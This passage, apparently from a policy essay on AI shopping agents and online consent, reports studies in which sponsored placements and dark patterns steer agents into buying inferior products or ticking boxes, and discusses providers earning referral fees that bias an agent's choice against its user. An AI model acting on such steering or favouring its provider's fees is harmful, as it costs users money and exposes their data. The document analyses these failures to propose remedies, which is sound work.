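A fee on sales is less dangerous than payment per lead, because the provider earns it only if the user buys something, but it can still distort the agent's choice. Suppose Insurer A charges $1,310 and pays the agent's provider nothing, while Insurer C charges $1,340 and pays a $50 referral fee. The provider earns $50 if the agent picks Insurer C, even though the user pays $30 more. The written grant for the insurance errand would allow this, since it caps the price but doesn't require the cheapest policy.

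Payment per lead could return in markets where companies already buy leads, such as insurance and loans. A provider paid this way would earn money each time its agent left a phone number and lose income each time the agent refused out of caution. Fluent's compliance staff had to argue for caution despite the same kind of loss.

Advertising can also steer an agent whose provider earns nothing from it. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of a shop's results. Agents bought it in none of 60 runs before the move and in 48 of 60 afterwards. They had opened its page in 45 of the earlier runs, so the slot did more than make them notice the product.

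### The case for agents

Consent farms relied on people having too little time to read, but an agent can read long forms quickly. The consent form behind the Urth Access robocalls linked to a list of 5,329 partners. An agent could read the whole list, compare it with the companies its user wants to hear from and leave the consent box empty. It could do this on every site without getting tired and approving requests unread, as people do. If enough agents refused, a ticked box would lose its value to lead buyers, and companies that wanted consent would have to ask for it openly or offer something in return.

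Pattison and colleagues also see collective benefits. Agents could compare the standard terms of competing services, find users with the same grievance and help them complain or leave together. This could counter what privacy scholars call digital resignation, the feeling that nobody can do anything about how companies use their data.

Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposes an agent that would make routine consent choices from a profile of the user, refer unclear or risky cases to the user, and keep its reasons open to review. If even the minimum consent seemed harmful, it would suggest a different site. However, a profile can be wrong, and *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) objects that predicting people's privacy choices from their data raises privacy concerns of its own and can take the decision away from them.

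Some products already refuse consent some of the time. Consent-O-Matic, a browser extension that *PrivAudit* (2026) used in an audit of websites, rejects cookie banners automatically. In tests by Ukani and colleagues, Claude for Chrome rejected all cookies whenever the banner got in its way, and Perplexity's Comet blocked the banners before they loaded. But none of the eight agents tested sent Global Privacy Control or a similar opt-out signal. These products show that automatic refusal is practical for cookies, but not that any agent on the market compares partner lists or reads marketing terms for its user.

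Refusing also works only if the website honours it. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) catalogues deceptive banners, including those on sites that place additional cookies after a visitor opts out. An agent that clicks "reject" on such a site can truthfully report that it refused, but the tracking continues.

### What each remedy would stop

| Remedy | Broad grant at sign-up | Honest agent ticks optional boxes | Operator submits strangers' details |
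|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Strong, if users can't waive it by signing up | Some: the provider has to fix known failures | None |
| Refusal by default | Strong, if the provider's terms can't override it | Strong, if the software enforces it | None |
| Ban on resale of acceptances | Some: partners can't pass the consent on | Some: fewer companies call | Strong against those who sell leads |
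| Disclosure of payments | Some: it reveals the motive | Little | None |
| Liability for buyers | Strong for calls, weak for other terms | Some: buyers have to check | Strong |

A duty of loyalty would require the provider to put its user's interests before its own. The law of agency already forbids representatives to take a benefit from the other side of a deal unless the person they represent agrees. If courts treated the provider as the user's legal agent, taking a secret $50 fee from Insurer C would break this rule. But the exception is a serious weakness, because a provider could obtain the user's agreement in the same unread terms. A statute could require a separate decision about each kind of payment and forbid some payments altogether, such as fees for leads. Courts would still have trouble with close cases, because the purchase would look the same whether the agent chose Insurer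 C for the fee it pays or for its better claims service.

Refusal by default is easier to check. The agent would decline marketing, data sharing and paid memberships unless the user had asked for them. If the site made one of these compulsory, the agent would ask the user or go elsewhere. People would sometimes miss a discount or a newsletter they would have liked. They could still opt in later, but if the agent ticked a box wrongly, the site might already have shared their phone number with hundreds of companies.

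The default has to be more than an instruction to the model. Ersoy and colleagues gave agents exact directions for avoiding a particular trap, and the agents still fell for it 43 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues told agents to check the cart for unrequested donations and memberships before paying, but such rules were often not enough. Li and colleagues had better results with software that made the agent write down the user's request before starting and gave it a tool for checking its decision before paying. With this software, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, bought the best product 67 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when the same advice was only in its prompt and 12 percent without help, but the runs took 2.6 times as long as normal. A similar check could look for ticked boxes before the agent submits a form, though the experiment tested only purchases.

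A ban on resale would make a consent useless to anyone except the companies named when the agent gave it. The ban would need an exception for comparison sites that pass details to insurers the user has chosen, or it would end a service people want. It would hurt operators who invent leads, because they make their money by selling them, but a company that collected a bad consent could still call the person itself.

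Disclosing payments is easy but can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure would be more useful to regulators and journalists, who could compare what an agent buys with who pays its provider.

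Making buyers liable is the best remedy against invented consents, because it doesn't depend on catching the operator. Operators may also have little money. Response Tree, for example, couldn't pay its $7 million penalty. An insurer that buys leads usually can pay, and US callers already have to prove consent. The law could add that a certificate showing a box was ticked is not enough when the session looks automated. The buyer would then need the user's own grant, naming that buyer. A real user's agent could supply this, and it would be hard to forge.

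Such liability would also give buyers a reason to inspect the websites their leads come from, and agents could help. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) compares an agent's findings with human judgments on the pages where 100 data brokers take people's requests to see their own data. A lead buyer could send a similar agent to each seller's form and have a person check a sample of its reports.
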